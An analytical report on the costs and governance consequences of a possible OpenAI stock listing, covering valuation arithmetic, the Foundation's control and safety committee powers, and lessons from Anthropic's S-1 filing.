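If OpenAI had sold $60 billion of new shares at a pre-money valuation of $852 billion, the buyers would have owned 6.6% of the company (60/912). At $1.25 trillion, the price OpenAI sought from private investors in the autumn, they would own 4.6% (60/1,310). By waiting for the higher price, the existing owners would keep another 2% of the company, worth about $26 billion.

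That is a small part of the $398 billion rise in the valuation, because existing owners would still have received 93.4% of the rise after an early sale. Each $100 billion rise or fall in the valuation after September changes the result of waiting by $6.6 billion. The table assumes the later price is fair and that OpenAI's business would be worth the same whenever it listed.

| Pre-money valuation in a later IPO | Stake sold for $60 billion | Existing owners' gain or loss from waiting |
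|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | 4.6% | $26 billion gain |
| $1 trillion | 5.7% | $10 billion gain |
| $852 billion | 6.6% | None |
| $600 billion | 9.1% | $17 billion loss |
| $400 billion | 13.0% | $30 billion loss |

Waiting would therefore cost the existing owners money if the later valuation were below $852 billion, even before counting the cost of a year without the $60 billion. If OpenAI had borrowed that sum for a year at 8.25%, the rate SoftBank pays on its five-year dollar bonds, the interest would have been about $5 billion. With that interest included, the owners would gain from waiting only if the later valuation exceeded about $927 billion.

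If OpenAI couldn't borrow, it might have to postpone computing projects and lose customers. A delay that made the business worth 2% less would wipe out the gain from selling shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI probably avoided this loss in 2026, because it reportedly had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

A failed offering could cost nearly as much as waiting might gain. Suppose OpenAI had published its S-1 in August, found too few buyers at $852 billion and then had to raise the $60 billion privately at $600 billion. If the business was worth $852 billion, the new investors would have received shares worth $83 billion, costing the existing owners $23 billion. A one-in-ten chance of this would cost them $2.3 billion on average. Suppliers might also ask for more money in advance after a public failure. But an IPO in 2027 could fail too, so this is a reason to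 wait only if investors are likely to be more willing to buy then.

Companies also usually sell IPO shares for less than the market will pay. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, so it missed out on about $14 billion from the shares it sold to the public, according to calculations by Ritter in Tully (2026), *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*. The same rise would cost OpenAI's owners about $10 billion on a $60 billion sale. Currency reports an average first-day rise of 32.4% for companies that sell no more than a tenth of their shares, as OpenAI would. A rise that large would cost OpenAI's owners $19 billion, most of what they could gain by waiting for a $1.25 trillion valuation. The banks' fee would be much smaller, at about $400 million if OpenAI paid the same percentage as Anthropic.

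If the March price was fair and OpenAI's valuation was as likely to rise by $250 billion as to fall by that much, waiting gave the owners an equal chance of gaining or losing about $16 billion. They could expect to profit from waiting only if they had good reason to think the market was undervaluing the company.

### Can the research reveal OpenAI's motive?

Baker and Wurgler could not tell from their debt results why companies sell shares at high prices. Managers may be exploiting overly optimistic investors, or they may be selling when buyers are least worried about hidden problems, in which case buyers need not be overpaying. Baker and Wurgler thought other evidence, including poor returns after share sales, favoured the first explanation. Helwege and Liang compared busy and quiet IPO markets and concluded that busy ones reflect more optimistic investors but "not necessarily active manipulation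 by managers".

These studies describe averages across hundreds or thousands of companies, so they can't show what one company's managers were thinking. Lowry's results suggest that companies' need for money and investors' optimism often influence listings at the same time. A company building data centres during an AI boom needs the most capital when investors are keenest to provide it, so an OpenAI listing at a high price would be consistent with both real need and opportunism.

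OpenAI's own behaviour is more informative. Altman refused in June to consider a listing below $1 trillion, and in November OpenAI left its private round unfilled rather than cut the price again. Both decisions suggest price mattered more than any immediate need for money. But OpenAI expects to burn far more cash by 2030 than it now has, so it could hold out for a higher price in 2026 and still need public investors later.

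Ritter told Schwab that large investors ask young companies that could raise another private round, "If you're so great, what's the rush to go public?" OpenAI will have to answer part of that question in its S-1, because the SEC requires companies to state how they plan to use the money they raise. Many say only "general corporate purposes". A detailed list of computing bills due within a year or two would be better evidence that OpenAI needs the money.

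## What would a listing change about control of OpenAI and its safety decisions?

People who bought OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange would have almost no say over who runs the company. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and none of the commitments OpenAI made in 2025 would end that power if the company went public. Public shareholders could still affect safety decisions indirectly, through the share price, staff pay and lawsuits.

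### Who appoints and removes directors

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and doesn't depend on its percentage stake, which the March round cut to roughly 22%. In October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for several commitments, including that the Foundation's board alone appoints the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares. Only that board can give up the shares.

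OpenAI writes that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", but other shareholders can remove directors too. The company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. Shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

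Such a vote would be very hard to win. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation owned 21% after an IPO, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take the votes of about 84% of the other shares. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Still, as Not For Private Gain points out, shareholders could use the rule against a director they thought too attached to the mission.

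A more serious weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. At the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. One of the seven had to leave the Group's board within a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

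The nonprofit's board did act against management once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors considered suing, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out, which supports a milder version of Weissman's criticism.

### What the safety committee can stop

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to make a model safer or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter may attend all the Group's board meetings as an observer and receives the same safety information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same powers among its conditions. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries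 are "all of humanity".

When the Group's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Public benefit status alone would only require them to balance the two. Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that the directors would not have to put the mission first unless the certificate required it. The certificate now requires this for safety and security, but not for other decisions where money and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

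The committee's exact powers are hard to judge from outside, because some are in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI had not published at the restructuring. The undertakings mention halting releases but do not make clear whether the committee could stop a training run or OpenAI's internal use of an unreleased model. Its members are part-time directors, who need full-time staff to check the work of thousands of employees.

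### What would survive a listing

| Power | Who has it now | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The Foundation | The Foundation must consent to any change that weakens its Class N rights, after giving California 21 days' notice |
| Removing directors | The Foundation, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote | The same protection for the Foundation's own power |
| Halting a model's release | The Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change |
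| Deciding safety issues by the mission alone | The Group's directors, who have no choice | The Foundation must consent to any change |
| Selling the company | The Group, with the Foundation's consent | The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control |

Companies usually adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they list, so OpenAI could rewrite these rules then. It would need the Foundation's consent to weaken the Foundation's rights, but most of the people giving that consent would also be directors of the Group. California's attorney general has no veto, though the notice period allows time to go to court. The overlap between the two boards is therefore a greater threat to the Foundation's control than the sale of shares.

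The Foundation must also approve most new shares that carry a vote in director elections. OpenAI probably wouldn't offer the public that vote, but the S-1 will have to set out which class of shares it is selling and what rights they have. It should also show whether Altman or other executives would get shares with extra votes, and how large the Foundation's warrant is. The number of authorised shares is already public, but it doesn't show any of this. OpenAI may issue up to 17.87 billion common and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, while $852 billion corresponds to only about 1.24 billion shares at the price Amazon paid.

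The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how control of the company is divided. The founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and buyers in the IPO get one vote a share. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's Class N shares, unlike OpenAI's, carry no votes and belong mainly to business partners. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

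Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. OpenAI might qualify for the same exemption because the Foundation appoints the whole board. OpenAI's commitments to California would still require a majority of independent directors, but the Group's board decides who counts as independent.

### How public shareholders could matter

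A listed company reports its results every quarter, so investors would soon see the cost of holding back a model. If OpenAI were valued at $1.25 trillion and a delay made investors think it was worth 5% less, it would lose about $63 billion in value, and the Foundation's stake would fall by about $14 billion. The Foundation's directors may not weigh that loss in a safety decision, but they would know about it. The same delay would also make a private company less valuable, though perhaps nobody would measure the loss until the next funding round.

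The rule against considering shareholders' interests also applies only to decisions that OpenAI treats as safety issues. To meet a quarterly target, the company could give safety researchers less computing power or announce an ambitious release date, and the safety committee might not become involved until the model was nearly ready. The Foundation could replace directors who allowed this, but by then employees might already have rushed or skipped safety work.

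The warrant gives the Foundation another reason to care about the share price. It requires a tenfold rise, which would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion, based on the restructuring valuation and before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the committee favor speed. The warrant exists whether or not OpenAI lists, but a daily share price would show the directors how far the shares were from the required price.

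Takeovers are a smaller danger. A bidder who bought most of OpenAI's shares still couldn't appoint the board, and the Foundation could refuse to approve a sale. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for changes, usually threaten to get their own candidates elected as directors. At OpenAI they could only argue in public or try to win the two-thirds vote.

These defences protect managers as well as the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. If most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers would protect them from shareholders without making the company any safer.

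The Foundation has less protection against pressure from staff. If their shares were publicly traded, employees could see how much a postponed release had cost them that day, and in 2023 employees defeated the board without having a vote. But employees who could sell their shares at any time would also find it easier to resign over safety, because they wouldn't have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

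Lawsuits would also become easier to bring. Delaware lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit and public benefit, but in a private company the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Investors could argue that the board had neglected either the mission or their returns. They would be unlikely to win damages over a genuine safety pause, because the certificate forbids OpenAI's directors to consider shareholders' returns in such a decision.

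Neither public benefit status nor the Foundation protects OpenAI from suits over misleading disclosure. If the company told investors that a model was safe while hiding serious test failures, and the shares later fell, buyers could sue under federal securities law. The threat of a suit is a reason to be accurate, but it can also make a company more guarded. Anthropic listed its own warnings about AI as a risk to investors because plaintiffs could cite them in court, according to Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026).

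### What Anthropic's filing brought out

Anthropic's S-1 is the best evidence that going public can help outsiders oversee an AI company. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it sees or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and thinks the trend would lead to even faster progress.

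Anthropic's account of this risk changed twice in fifteen days:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred in the past. It added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported.
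- On 10 November, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the three versions and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors were due to buy shares the following week, and leaving out something this important could have exposed the company to lawsuits. That probably influenced the timing, but Anthropic might have published the news anyway. The day before, it had said it planned to release more about acceleration soon.

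In the disclosure, Anthropic gave little evidence and didn't name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR, an outside evaluator, had seen more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A listing would not remove that reason for secrecy, so OpenAI would need outside evaluators even after publishing an S-1.

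The filing revealed more about money. On 2 November Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, Rijo reports. It blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Those quarterly figures were unaudited, but they carried legal liability, unlike leaks to journalists. Published estimates of OpenAI's commitments differ widely, so a reliable total would help outsiders judge how much revenue OpenAI needs to pay its suppliers, and therefore how hard it would be to delay a product.

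An S-1 is written for people buying shares. Anthropic devoted about 30% of its filing to risks, but Chakravorti objects that it counted harm to the public only where that might cost Anthropic money. He proposes a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. OpenAI already has to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, whether or not it is listed. Those reports may not satisfy Chakravorti, who criticises Anthropic's public benefit disclosures for describing effort instead of results.

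### The argument for staying private

In *The real reason not to IPO*, an opinion piece for Semafor, Albergotti (2026) contrasts OpenAI and Anthropic today with the research laboratories they once were, without revenue models or Wall Street analysts. Researchers in such a laboratory can abandon a dangerous project without explaining to investors where next year's growth will come from.

Anthropic's filing gives this argument some support. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. By his reading, it also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Anthropic's business plan depends on the kind of rapid progress that its safety policy treats as a reason for extra precautions.

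But years ago OpenAI stopped being the kind of laboratory Albergotti describes. It has suppliers to pay and private investors to satisfy, and Brockman has already told staff to put quick revenue first. A listing would add to this commercial pressure by bringing analysts and a daily share price, but OpenAI would still face it as a private company.

Nobody can yet measure how much a listing would add. Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November, and the company has not reported quarterly results as a listed company. Google's AI laboratory has belonged to a listed company for years, but Google's advertising profits make it a poor comparison for a company that loses money on AI.

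Altman told Fortune in September, according to Ma, that "we have put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time" and that the present moment was "kind of why". He meant that OpenAI must be able to act against its shareholders' interests when the mission requires it. The Foundation would have the same legal powers immediately after a listing. If Altman still thinks safety is a reason to stay private, he presumably expects public shareholders to influence the company even though they can't choose its directors.
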